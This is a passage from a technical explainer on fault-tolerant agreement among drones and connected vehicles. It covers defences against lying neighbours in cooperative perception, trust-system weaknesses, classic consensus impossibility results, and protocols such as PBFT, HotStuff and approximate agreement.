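The method that guarantees a point among the honest positions is impractical here, because tolerating two liars would take 2,003 vehicles even for a map of 1,000 numbers. Researchers have instead looked for a group of vehicles whose combined data give a believable result.

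ROBOSAC, which Yiming Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a vehicle test random subsets of its neighbours. The vehicle combines a subset's data with its own and compares the result with what its own sensors show. If the two disagree, it tries another subset. With two attackers among six neighbours, a random pair is free of attackers 40% of the time, so the search takes 2.5 attempts on average. A random group of four is free of attackers only once in 15 attempts on average. The larger group covers more of the road, but the vehicle needs to know roughly how many attackers there are to choose a sensible size.

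*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by having the vehicle repeatedly divide its neighbours in half. If a half agrees with the vehicle's own view, the vehicle accepts all its members. Otherwise it divides that half again, until it has isolated the attackers. If the attacker is vehicle 6 among neighbours 2 to 7, the vehicle might check {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, then {5} and {6, 7}, then {6} and {7}.

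That is six checks, the same number as testing each neighbour separately. In Hu and colleagues' tests with five vehicles, the method averaged 6.7 checks and never needed more than 8, while ROBOSAC averaged 7.1 and sometimes needed 46. Testing one by one would have taken five checks, so halving helps only in larger groups with few attackers.

Speed is a problem for all of these methods. On a computer with four graphics processors, Hu and colleagues' method took 1.71 s to check a group of five, during which the drones would fly 34 m. ROBOSAC took 1.62 s and one-by-one testing took 1.55 s.

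Hu and colleagues also adjust the agreement threshold during operation and offer a proof that this keeps both kinds of classification error below chosen limits. In the proof, they mistake the score that 95% of honest groups fall below for one that only 5% fall below, so the guarantee does not hold. Their experiments may still support the method.

### When the vehicle's own view may be false

A vehicle can't use its own view as a reference if an attacker has fooled its sensors, for instance by firing a laser at its scanner. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, therefore trust no vehicle in advance. Their method, PRBI, compares each result with the one it accepted a moment earlier. They assume the attacker controls a fixed set of vehicles, which may include the victim but never every vehicle.

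They measure the similarity of two frames by dividing the number of matching objects by the number of distinct objects across both. If each frame has ten objects and nine match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. If only four match, it is 4/16, or 0.25. In their data, honest frames scored around 0.8 and attacked frames rarely exceeded 0.3, so they set the threshold at 0.35.

When the similarity falls below this threshold, the vehicle splits everyone into two groups, the most suspicious and the rest, and checks each group against the reference. It records how often each vehicle's group has passed. With k attackers, a randomly chosen group contains none of them about once in 2ᵏ attempts, so the vehicle can estimate k from the overall pass rate. For example, a rate of one quarter suggests two attackers. It suspects the vehicles whose groups almost never pass.

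In simulations with five vehicles, PRBI identified every attacker. It wrongly accused 6% of honest vehicles when two of the five were attackers, and none in the tests with other numbers of attackers. It averaged 2.5 checks per frame and reached a verdict in two to four frames. With 15 vehicles it took about 100 frames, and with 20 it took up to 500. Yu and colleagues give no running time in seconds.

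The table gives average precision at 50% overlap, a score out of 100 for how well a system finds objects and places boxes around them. The first two rows use projected gradient descent, a standard method for calculating misleading changes. The third row averages results across three attack methods.

| Test | No attack | Own sensors only | Attack, no defence | ROBOSAC | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
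| CP-uniGuard, simulated data (V2X-Sim) | 81.8 | 64.1 | 44.2 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| CP-uniGuard, real-world data (DAIR-V2X) | 59.4 | Not reported | 36.6 | 42.2 | 58.3 |
| PRBI, simulated data (V2X-Sim) | 80.7 | 56.4 | 13.7 | 64.1 | 69.9 |

The no-defence scores show that the attacks in the PRBI tests did more damage, so the results for the new methods are not directly comparable. In both sets of simulated tests, an undefended vehicle under attack did worse than one that ignored its neighbours.

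### Exploiting a trust system

An agent can earn trust through honest behaviour and then tell one important lie. After ten minutes of accurate reports at ten a second, a drone's record might be Beta(5400, 600), with a mean of 0.9. One clear lie, even with the multiplier of 5, would lower the mean only to 0.899. The designer can cap α + β so that recent behaviour matters more. With a cap of 20, the same lie would lower the mean from 0.9 to 0.74. However, the cap also makes old offences fade faster, and the drop still comes after the lie, which is too late if the formation has already relied on it to fly under the helicopter.

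An attacker can also gain influence through a *Sybil attack*, in which it pretends to be many agents. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest giving new agents uncertain starting scores to limit each one's influence, but this doesn't limit their combined influence. Ten fake drones with trust scores of 0.5 have a total weight of 5, more than the 4.5 of five honest drones with scores of 0.9. The fakes can also confirm one another's reports of objects that don't exist.

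The formation can prevent this by accepting only the seven signing keys that it registered before take-off. Vehicles on an open road have no such list, so they need physical evidence that each identity belongs to a separate vehicle, such as a camera image of the vehicle or the direction of its radio signal. A hijacked vehicle with a valid key can still send false reports, but it counts only once.

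Checking neighbours' reports against a vehicle's own view also works badly in blind spots, where those reports are most useful. Hu and colleagues' scoring formula for detected objects checks only whether each object the vehicle can see also appears in the combined result, so it can let through reports of both hidden pedestrians and imaginary ones. Their formula for labelled maps lowers the score when neighbours add something the vehicle cannot see, so it can count a truthful report against its sender. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who coordinate false objects in a blind spot may escape detection.

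The field-of-view check treats missing objects more fairly, but it relies on each agent to describe its own view truthfully. A compromised drone could leave a crane out of its report and claim its camera was pointing elsewhere. Hallyburton and Pajic did not test this attack, but they expect the resulting disagreements to reveal it.

An accurate minority can look like attackers, as the working sensor did in the A321 incident. If a trust system gave the two frozen sensors scores of 0.9 and the working sensor 0.2, the working sensor's weight would fall from a third to a tenth, making the estimate worse. A designer can reduce this risk by including a different kind of measurement, so that the same fault is unlikely to affect every source.

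Another weakness of PRBI is that its similarity score covers the whole scene. If an attacker hides one car out of 20 and nothing else changes, the score is 0.95, far above the threshold. The hidden car could be the one directly ahead, although Yu and colleagues argue that an attack does little harm if the similarity stays high. They also assume that the first frame is correct and that all the compromised vehicles attack together. If attackers took turns instead, each could sometimes be in a group that passed, and until PRBI reaches a verdict, it readmits any vehicle with even one pass.

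### Attackers who know the defence

PRBI's perfect detection rate and CP-uniGuard's accuracy come from tests in which the attackers tried to cause as much error as possible but did not try to pass the checks. An informed attacker could tell a smaller lie. Hu and colleagues accept that someone who knew a vehicle's recent history could stay just inside its changing threshold. The results therefore do not show how often either defence would catch an attacker who had studied it.

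Some protections do not depend on the attacker's ignorance:

- Trimming before weighting keeps the estimate within the honest range as long as no more than f reports are false, whatever the trust scores.
- A fixed list of keys prevents one drone from counting as several, unless it obtains the other drones' keys.
- Signatures can prove equivocation. If drone 6 signs reports of both 130 m and 100 m for the same measurement, anyone with both messages can show that it is faulty.

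The third protection gives the drones a sound reason to exclude drone 6 and lower f from 2 to 1. It does not help if drone 6 tells everyone the same lie.

Signed raw sensor data would let neighbours repeat the calculation behind a report and catch software that had added or removed an object. But a signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, since a fooled scanner produces false raw data. Raw data also takes far more bandwidth. Hallyburton and Pajic estimate that their summaries need less than 35 kilobits a second for one tracked object, while uncompressed high-definition images at ten frames a second need nearly 500 megabits a second. The drones could save bandwidth by requesting raw data only when reports conflict.

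Each drone also calculates trust from the messages it has received. Drone 1 may have both of drone 6's contradictory reports while drone 2 has only one, so drone 1 excludes drone 6 and drone 2 still counts its reports. The drones have to agree on which drones are excluded before they can act on an exclusion together.

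## When exact agreement is possible and how to reach it

Excluding drone 6 is an exact decision, like passing under the helicopter, because every honest drone has to make the same choice. Whether they can guarantee this depends on how many drones may lie, whether they can sign messages, which radio links they have, and how late messages can arrive.

### Three generals and one traitor

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that without signatures, n agents can reach exact agreement despite f Byzantine agents among them if and only if n is at least 3f + 1. According to Microsoft's summary of the paper, people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

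Lamport and colleagues showed why three are too few, using a commander and two lieutenants. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat".

- If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander ordered both to attack, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
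- If the commander is the traitor, he sent each lieutenant a different order, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the "retreat" he received. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

The result extends to larger groups. If a protocol worked for six drones with two liars, each of the three generals could run the software of two drones. One traitor would then control only two drones, so the protocol would also work for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues rely on Pease and colleagues for the rigorous proof, and advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like these.

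With a fourth agent, the group can tolerate one liar. Suppose drone 4 sends 130 m to drones 1 and 3 but 100 m to drone 2. In a second round, drones 1, 2 and 3 exchange the values they received, and each takes the majority of its three values.

| Receiver | Directly from drone 4 | Relayed by the other two | Value recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 130 m | 100 m, 130 m | 130 m |
| Drone 2 | 100 m | 130 m, 130 m | 130 m |
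| Drone 3 | 130 m | 130 m, 100 m | 130 m |

If drone 4 had sent three different values, all three honest drones would have found no majority and recorded "no value". Drone 4 also can't distort an honest drone's report, because the other two versions of that report match.

For f liars, Pease and colleagues' procedure takes f + 1 rounds. In each round after the first, the drones relay what they heard in the previous round. The number of messages grows quickly. In Lamport and colleagues' version, one report among seven drones takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages, so all seven reports take 1,092.

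### Equivocation without an attacker

Lamport and colleagues describe how a broken component can give two computers different values even if both read the same wire. If the voltage lies between the levels for 0 and 1, one computer may read it as a 0 and the other as a 1.

Kevin Driscoll, a Honeywell engineer who has helped document such faults, describes one from May 2008, when technicians were loading propellant for Space Shuttle mission STS-124. One of the shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Seconds later a second did too, and during troubleshooting the remaining two began to disagree with each other. All four were working correctly, and the cause was a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all of them.

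A drone with a slightly slow clock could cause the same problem. If its report reaches one neighbour just before the cut-off and another just after, only the first counts it.

### What signatures change

With signatures, a liar can still lie about its own reading or refuse to pass on a message, but it can't alter an honest drone's message. Pease and colleagues proved that agreement is then possible with any number of liars, as long as messages arrive within a known time. Each drone adds its signature to every signed value it receives and forwards it. At the end, it records a sender's value if it has seen exactly one, and "no value" if it has seen more than one.

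Microsoft's summary gives a stricter requirement of 2f + 1 agents with signatures. The two figures are compatible if they describe different tasks. The drones can agree on a list of signed reports even if most of the reports are false, but they need an honest majority to get a true altitude from that list.

With two liars, the protocol needs a third round. Suppose drone 6 signs 130 m for everyone and secretly signs 100 m for its accomplice, drone 7. In the second round, drone 7 forwards the 100 m to drone 1 alone. If the protocol stopped there, drone 1 would record "no value" and the other honest drones would record 130 m. In the third round, drone 1 forwards the contradictory value to everyone. The liars can't send a new value to just one honest drone in that round, because a value arriving in the third round must have three signatures. At least one of those signatures is from an honest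 drone, which has already sent the value to everyone.

Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch proved in 1982 that every protocol needs f + 1 rounds in the worst case. Later work showed that this holds with signatures, and even if faulty agents only crash.

### Missing links

Without signatures, two honest drones that can't hear each other directly need at least 2f + 1 separate routes between them. If they had only 2f, the f liars could occupy half of the routes and change every message on them. The receiver would get one version from f routes and another from the other f, and could not tell which was true. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), which applies this theory to language-model agents, gives the condition as f < κ/2, where κ is the network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal can split it.

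With f = 2, the formation needs a connectivity of five, so it can lose at most three of its 21 links, and no more than one per drone. A ring has a connectivity of two, so without signatures it can't tolerate even one liar.

Signatures relax this condition too. Lamport and colleagues proved that it is enough for the honest agents to form a connected network among themselves. The seven drones in a ring could then tolerate two neighbouring liars, because the other five would still form a chain. Relaying along the chain would take six rounds instead of three. If the liars were not neighbours, they would split the honest drones into two groups and could block all messages between the groups.

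### When messages have no time limit

The results so far assume that a drone knows when to stop waiting. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that if delays have no limit and even one agent may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision. This holds even if no agent lies, every message eventually arrives intact, and only one agent has to decide for the protocol to succeed.

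The proof calls a state bivalent if "pass" and "hover" are both still possible outcomes. It has two steps.

1. Some starting state is bivalent. Line up the starting states from "all prefer hover" to "all prefer pass", changing one drone's preference at a time. If none were bivalent, there would be two adjacent states with different outcomes that differ only in one drone's preference. But if that drone never sends anything, the others can't tell the two states apart and must reach the same outcome in both.
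2. Any waiting message can arrive without settling the outcome. Suppose it could not. Then at some point, delivering message A at once would lead to "hover", while delivering message B first and then A would lead to "pass". If the messages go to different drones, their order makes no difference, so they must go to the same drone. If that drone stops, the others must still decide, without knowing which message it received first. Yet the outcome was supposed to depend on exactly that.

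Repeating step 2 for each waiting message gives an unlucky sequence of delays that can keep the drones undecided forever. This can happen even if every message arrives and no drone crashes, because the possibility of a crash prevents the drones from waiting to hear from everyone. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) describes how, if a protocol does wait, the system slowly shuts down as the waiting spreads outwards from the crashed agent.

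Fischer and colleagues proposed making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring less of the protocol, for example only that it terminate with probability 1. They did not conclude that agreement is impossible in practice.

### Partial synchrony

Dwork and colleagues worked out how many agents are needed for agreement under partial synchrony, where message delays may exceed a limit at first but eventually stay below it. Tolerating f faulty agents takes at least 2f + 1 agents if the faults are crashes or lost messages, and at least 3f + 1 if they are Byzantine, even with signatures.

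To see why signatures don't help, suppose there are six drones and two are liars. Drones 1 and 2 want to pass, drones 3 and 4 want to hover, and interference delays all messages between the two pairs. The liars tell drones 1 and 2 that they also want to pass, and tell drones 3 and 4 that they want to hover. Each honest pair counts four drones, including itself, that want the same thing. Neither pair can wait for the other two drones, because they might be faulty and never reply, so the pairs reach opposite decisions. The liars did this by signing their own false statements, without forging anyone else's signature. With a seventh, honest drone, the pairs could not both collect enough support.

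### Deciding by chance

Fischer and colleagues' proof applies only to deterministic protocols, as Michael, in *Randomized Consensus*, points out. Michael Ben-Or published a randomised protocol in 1983. If two of the seven drones may crash and none of them lies, each round of it works as follows:

1. Each drone sends its current choice to everyone and waits until it has choices from five drones, including its own.
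2. If at least four name the same choice, it proposes that choice. Otherwise it sends "no proposal". It again waits for messages from five drones.
3. If at least three propose the same choice, it decides on that choice. If only one or two do, it adopts the choice for the next round. If nobody does, it flips a coin.

Two drones can't propose different choices, because each choice would need support from four of the seven. If one drone decides after seeing three proposals, every other drone that hears from five must see at least one of those proposals and adopt the same choice. All the surviving drones therefore decide in the next round.

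The protocol ends with probability 1, but the number of rounds it will take can't be known in advance. If all seven drones flip coins, the results match once in 64 rounds on average. Later protocols give every agent the same coin, which makes a match much more likely. Ben-Or's version for Byzantine agents needs more than 5f agents, or 11 drones if two are liars. Gabriel Bracha reduced the requirement to 3f + 1 in 1984.

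### When any message may be lost

In the coordinated-attack problem, the agents must all decide by a fixed round, even though any message may be lost. No agent lies or crashes. In Aspnes's version, two generals on opposite sides of an enemy army communicate by carrier pigeon. If only one attacks, the enemy will slaughter his troops.

No deterministic protocol can guarantee that the generals agree, unless they always do the same thing regardless of the messages. The sender of the last message to arrive can't tell whether it arrived, so he acts the same way if it is lost. If the protocol guarantees agreement, the other general must match him, so losing the message changes neither general's decision. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on until no messages remain. The generals would therefore make the same decision whether all the messages arrived or none did.

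Nicola Santoro and Peter Widmayer proved that deterministic agreement is impossible even if only n − 1 messages can disappear in each round. For the formation, that is six of the 42 messages, the number lost when one drone's transmitter fails for a round. A different drone's transmitter may fail in the next round.

George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found a randomised protocol that limits the risk of disagreement. For R rounds it works as follows:

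1. One drone secretly picks a random number from 1 to R, called the key, and includes it in its messages.
2. Each drone counts its "information level". It reaches level 1 when it knows every drone's preference and the key, and moves up a level when it learns that all the others have reached its current one.
3. After the last round, a drone passes if everyone wanted to pass and its level is at least as high as the key. Otherwise it hovers.

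The drones' levels never differ by more than one. If some are at level 12 and others at level 13, they disagree only if the key is 13, which has a probability of 1/R.

Varghese and Lynch proved that no protocol could get the worst-case risk of disagreement below 1/(R + 1), which is 3.2% for 30 rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, closed the small gap by raising this lower bound to 1/R, or 3.3%. Such bounds hold because the drones must certainly pass if all want to and every message arrives, but must certainly hover if no message arrives, since a drone that hears nothing can't rule out that another wants to hover. Removing the messages round by round leads from the first case to the second in about R steps, over which the probability of passing falls from 100% to 0%. Each step can change that probability by no more than the risk of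 disagreement, so the risk must be at least about 1/R.

These figures describe the worst pattern of lost messages, and the risk may be much lower under ordinary interference. They also assume that whatever causes the losses can't read the key. Even so, adding rounds is a poor way to reduce the risk, because getting it down to one in a million would take a million rounds, or nearly 28 hours at 100 ms each.

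Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone (2014) concluded in *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* that connected vehicles can't rely on reaching consensus within a bounded time because their radio links lose messages.

A protocol for partial synchrony avoids the problem only by letting drones remain undecided. If the designer adds a rule that any drone still undecided after two seconds hovers, every drone must again choose by a fixed time, and one may pass while its neighbour hovers.

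### Common knowledge

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained these failures in terms of what agents know about one another. Suppose drone 1 sends "pass at 12:00:10" to drone 2.

- When the message arrives, drone 2 knows the plan, but drone 1 doesn't know that it does.
- Drone 2 acknowledges the message. Drone 1 now knows that drone 2 knows, but drone 2 can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived.
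- Drone 1 acknowledges the acknowledgement, and now has the same doubt about its own message.

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses proved that guaranteed simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and that messages that may be lost can't create it. Each successful exchange adds only one level of "everyone knows", so no finite number of exchanges is enough. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that the levels in Varghese and Lynch's protocol correspond exactly to these levels of knowledge.

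A guaranteed delivery time removes the difficulty. If every drone knows that the plan will reach all of them by 12:00:01, then at that time they all have it, they all know that the others have it, and so on, without any acknowledgements.

The table summarizes the conditions, for a formation with up to two faulty drones.

| Messages and faults | Condition for exact agreement | Seven drones, f = 2 |
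|---|---|---|
| Known time limit, liars without signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1, connectivity ≥ 2f + 1, at least f + 1 rounds | Possible if no drone lacks more than one link, and in 3 rounds with all links |
| Known time limit, liars with signatures | Honest agents connected, at least f + 1 rounds | Possible, in 3 rounds with all links |
| Limit holds eventually, crashes only | n ≥ 2f + 1 | Possible, and 5 drones would be enough |
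| Limit holds eventually, liars with or without signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | Possible, at an unknown time |
| No time limit, deterministic protocol | None if one agent may crash | No guarantee of a decision |
| No time limit, randomised protocol, liars | n ≥ 3f + 1 | Possible with probability 1, at an unknown time |
| Any message may be lost, decision by round R | None, and the risk of disagreement is at least 1/R | 3.3% after 30 rounds in the worst case |

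### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

When two drones may lie and the link is unreliable, seven is the minimum number of drones needed to reach exact agreement under partial synchrony. In 1999, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a widely used protocol for this setting.

PBFT decides by quorum, a group large enough that any two such groups share an honest member. With seven drones, a quorum is five. Two groups of five have at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members in common, and at most two of them can be liars.

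One drone, say drone 1, acts as leader. Its plan is for the formation to pass at 12:00:10 in the order 1 to 7. The drones sign all their messages.

1. Pre-prepare: drone 1 sends its proposal to the others, with a number identifying its term as leader.
2. Prepare: each drone checks the proposal. If it accepts, it tells all the others and will not accept a competing proposal from the same term. A drone is "prepared" when it knows that five drones, including the leader and itself, support the proposal.
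3. Commit: each prepared drone tells all the others that it is prepared. A drone decides when it has five of these messages, including its own.

The 115 m rule belongs in the check in step 2. Each drone should reject a proposal to pass unless the attached evidence rules out lower altitudes.

A lying leader can't get quorums for two proposals in the same term. Suppose drone 6 is the leader and proposes "pass" to some drones and "hover" to others, and both it and drone 7 support both proposals. The five honest drones each support only one, so the two proposals receive at most 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 expressions of support in total, and two quorums would need 10.

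The commit phase protects a decision if the leader changes. Each drone starts a timer when it expects a proposal. If the timer runs out, the drone asks for the next drone to take over and sends signed proof of the latest proposal for which it was prepared. The new leader must collect these messages from five drones. If any contain such proof, it must resubmit the most recent of those proposals.

Suppose drone 3 decides to pass and then loses contact before any other drone has decided. It had received commit messages from five drones, at least three of them honest. Any five drones that report to the new leader include at least one of those three, because only four of the seven drones are not among them. The new leader therefore receives proof of the proposal to pass. It can't hide the proof, because it has to show the others the five messages its own proposal relies on.

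None of this depends on timing, so two honest drones never decide differently, however bad the link is. Liveness does depend on timing. If interference separates drones 1 to 4 from drones 5 to 7, neither group has a quorum and nobody decides. PBFT doubles its timer with each change of leader, so when the link recovers, an honest leader eventually has enough time to finish. At most two leaders in a row can be liars. PBFT can have only three phases for any f without breaking the worst-case bound of f + 1 rounds because faulty leaders lead to extra terms.

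The drones may decide at different times. One drone may have already decided that the formation will pass at 12:00:10 while its neighbour is still waiting for a fifth commit message. PBFT will never lead the neighbour to decide to hover, but it doesn't guarantee that the neighbour will reach the first drone's decision before 12:00:10.

### HotStuff and faster protocols

In PBFT, every drone sends its votes to every other drone, so the traffic grows with the square of the group's size. HotStuff, which Maofan Yin, Dahlia Malkhi and colleagues published in 2019, sends everything through the leader. The leader collects a quorum of signed votes, combines them into one short certificate and sends it to every drone.

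HotStuff also adds a phase so that replacing a leader works the same way as normal operation. A new leader can continue as soon as a quorum has replied, without waiting for the longest possible delay. HotStuff-2, which Malkhi and Kartik Nayak proposed in 2023, removes the extra phase, and its new leader waits only when it may have missed a recent certificate.

The following counts are for one decision by seven drones, with a working leader and no lost messages.

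| Protocol | Successive message delays | Messages over separate links | Radio broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 3 | 84 | 14 |
| HotStuff | 7 | 42 | 22 |
| HotStuff-2 | 5 | 30 | 15 |

HotStuff's savings matter most to groups of hundreds of servers with separate connections. In a small formation that shares a radio channel, one broadcast reaches every neighbour, so PBFT needs fewer transmissions than HotStuff. PBFT is also faster. At 100 ms per message, its three delays take 0.3 s, compared with 0.7 s for HotStuff.

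More drones could reduce the delay further. Ittai Abraham, Nayak and colleagues proved in 2021 that with an honest leader and a good network, two message delays are enough if n is at least 5f − 1 (nine drones for two liars), while smaller groups need three.

### Agreeing on the reports

The drones could use PBFT to agree on the helicopter's altitude. The leader can propose either an estimate it has calculated or a set of signed reports from which every drone calculates the estimate.

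If the leader proposes an estimate, the other drones can only compare it with what they know. If each accepts any value within 4 m of its own reading, a lying leader could propose 125 m, even though the true altitude is 121 m and no honest drone measured more than 124 m. The drones that measured 121, 122 and 124 m would accept it, and with the two liars they make a quorum. In general, an accepted estimate can be up to 8 m from the truth, because it can differ by 4 m from an honest drone's reading, which can also be off by 4 m.

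Agreeing on the reports before fusing them preserves the fusion rule's protection. In the procedure Pease and colleagues designed for this purpose, the honest processors first agree on a list containing one value from each processor, and then each applies the same averaging or filtering function to it. Morales-Ponce and colleagues use the same order for vehicles, collecting values from all of them before applying one deterministic function.

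With PBFT, the leader can't wait for all seven reports, since two drones may stay silent. It must be able to propose a set of only five, and a lying leader can choose which five. It might leave out the reports of 118 and 120 m and include two false reports of 300 m. After dropping the two highest and two lowest of the five, each drone would be left with 124 m, which is still within the range of the honest reports. Using all seven reports would give 122.3 m.

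The leader could also leave out the reports of 122 and 124 m. Marzullo's method may then give a lower limit of 114 m, as it may when those two reports are late, and the drones have to hover. A lying leader can therefore prevent a safe pass, but it can't get an unsafe one approved by choosing which reports to include.

| What the drones agree on | What a lying leader can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's estimate | Move the estimate outside the honest range | One run with short messages |
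| At least five signed reports | Leave out up to two honest reports | One run with longer messages |
| All seven reports, each agreed separately | No more than any other liar | Seven runs, and a known limit on delays |

Drones with identical reports are sure to reach identical decisions only if they also do identical calculations. If each widened the reports according to its own clock, one might calculate a lower limit of 115.1 m and another 114.9 m. The proposal should include the time for which the drones calculate the altitude. The drones also need the same version of the fusion software and the same rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a computer slightly different sums.

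### The same value, true or false

The solution by Lamport and colleagues guarantees only that all processors use the same input. A faulty input device can still supply a meaningless value, so important inputs need several separate devices. The processors still need the protocol to ensure that they all use the same readings from those devices.

Even a working device can give two processors different values if they read it while its reading is changing. For example, one may read a clock just before it advances and the other just after. Lamport and colleagues note that taking medians in their algorithms keeps the agreed value within the range of values the device supplied.

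Agents can also agree perfectly on a choice that one of them has manipulated. *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) studies agents that want to reach agreement but would each prefer their own choice to win. It proves that if even one agent may crash, no protocol can guarantee, whatever crashes occur, that each agent's choice has a fair chance and that no agent has a reason to cheat.

The proof uses a single suppressed message. Suppose only drone 5 wants to pass, and it crashes after telling no one but drone 3. If drone 3 prefers to hover, it can pretend the message never arrived. The remaining drones then all decide to hover, and none of them can tell that drone 3 influenced the result.

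## Settling for approximate or partial agreement

Exact agreement may come too late for the drones, or a bad link may prevent it altogether. Some tasks can do with less.

| Weaker goal | What the honest agents end with | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate agreement | Values close to one another and inside the range of the honest inputs | Small differences do no harm, as with speed and spacing |
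| k-set agreement | At most k different decisions | Agents that decide differently do not get in each other's way |
| Cooperation by enough agents | Either nobody acts, or at least a required number do | The action is safe for those who take it and for those who stay out |

### Trimming and averaging in rounds

In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986) let the designer choose how close the final values must be. In each round, every agent sends its current value to all the others and replaces it with the trimmed mean of the values it receives.

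The five honest drones start with altitudes that span 6 m. The liars do the most damage by sending two very high values to some drones and two very low ones to others. If the honest values are a to e in ascending order, the first group averages c, d and e, and the second averages a, b and c, so their results differ by (d + e − a − b)/3, which is 2.7 m here. The liars can then keep two honest drones at the bottom of the range and two at the top, so each later round leaves two-thirds of the previous gap.

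Dolev and colleagues improved on this by averaging only the lowest surviving value and every f-th one after it. With seven drones, three values survive, and each drone averages the lowest and highest. The worst-case gap is then (c + e)/2 − (a + c)/2, half the previous one.

| Rounds completed | Largest gap, averaging all three | Largest gap, averaging lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 m | 6.00 m |
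| 1 | 2.67 m | 3.00 m |
| 2 | 1.78 m | 1.50 m |
| 3 | 1.19 m | 0.75 m |
| 4 | 0.79 m | 0.38 m |
| 5 | 0.53 m | 0.19 m |
| 6 | 0.35 m | 0.09 m |

To get within 0.5 m, the drones need six rounds with the plain average, flying 12 m in that time, or four rounds with the improved one, flying 8 m. Dolev and colleagues proved that, with these numbers, no averaging rule that always stays inside the honest range can guarantee to cut the disagreement by more than half in a single round.

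In their protocol, each agent uses the spread of the values it first receives to calculate how many rounds to run. A single false report of 300 m would make the spread look like 182 m and raise the number of rounds from four to nine. The drones can avoid this by setting the number of rounds to four before take-off, because their honest readings of the same altitude can never be more than 8 m apart, and halving 8 m four times gives 0.5 m.

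Approximate agreement needs 168 messages here, compared with 1,092 for exact agreement without signatures. It also tolerates faults that move from drone to drone, as long as no more than two drones are faulty at a time. A drone that recovers can rejoin by sending an arbitrary value and averaging as usual. Approximate agreement is no faster, though, since exact agreement takes three rounds under the same conditions. The rounds also don't make the estimates more accurate, and the final altitude can still be 4 m from the truth.

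### Approximate agreement without a time limit

Approximate agreement remains possible when messages can take any amount of time to arrive, but exact agreement does not. The impossibility proof by Fischer and colleagues relies on an outcome that must switch from "hover" to "pass" at some point, perhaps because of one message. An average doesn't have to switch this way, because a missing message shifts it only a little and later rounds shrink the resulting difference.

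Since f of the n agents may never reply, each agent must move on after receiving n − f values. Two honest agents may therefore average values from different sets of senders. The simple method of Dolev and colleagues needs at least 5f + 1 agents, so a group with two liars needs at least 11 drones.

With seven drones, it can fail completely. Each drone waits for five values, drops the two lowest and two highest, and keeps the middle one. Suppose the drones at 118 and 120 m hear each other, the drone at 121 m and two false reports of 0 m. Their middle value is 118 m. The drones at 122 and 124 m hear each other, the drone at 121 m and two false reports of 300 m, so their middle value is 124 m. The gap is still 6 m, and the liars can do the same in every round.

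Attiya, Flam and Welch (2025) proved in *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience* that when n is more than 3f but at most 5f, no protocol can guarantee to finish within a fixed number of rounds if its agents move on after any n − f messages. A better averaging formula would not remove this limit, so the agents have to wait for messages with particular contents.

In reliable broadcast, which Gabriel Bracha introduced, each drone repeats a sender's value to all the others, and a value can go forward only after five matching repeats. Honest drones repeat only one value per sender, so a liar can't get two different values through. In 2004, Ittai Abraham, Yonatan Amit and Danny Dolev added a step that ensures any two honest agents hold values from at least n − f of the same senders. This lowered the required number of agents to 3f + 1, so seven drones are enough.

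The extra step makes traffic grow with the cube of the group's size. *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (2024) uses a different method that reduces this growth to the square. With either method the drones will finish, but it is impossible to predict when.

### Networks with missing links

Agents in a large network may hear from only a few neighbours and know nothing about the rest of the layout. In 2013, Heath LeBlanc and colleagues published a trimming rule for this case called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). Each agent ignores the f highest of its neighbours' values that are above its own, and the f lowest of those below. If there are fewer than f values on either side, it ignores all of them on that side. It then takes a weighted average of the remaining values and its own.

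A well-connected network is not always enough for this rule. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example that works with eight drones in two groups of four. Each drone hears the other three in its group and one partner in the other group. Splitting this network would require removing four drones, so exact agreement is possible despite one liar.

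Suppose the first group holds 118 m and the second holds 124 m, with f = 1. Each drone hears one value that differs from its own, ignores it as the most extreme, and keeps its own, so the groups never agree even if no drone lies.

Zhang and colleagues use a stricter measure than connectivity. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The eight-drone network is only 1-robust. W-MSR is guaranteed to work if the network is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than f faulty neighbours. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) adds that, for every f, W-MSR fails on some 2f-robust network.

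A network can fall short of the condition and still succeed. When f = 2, the condition requires 5-robustness. Seven fully linked drones are only 4-robust, but trimming still works for them.

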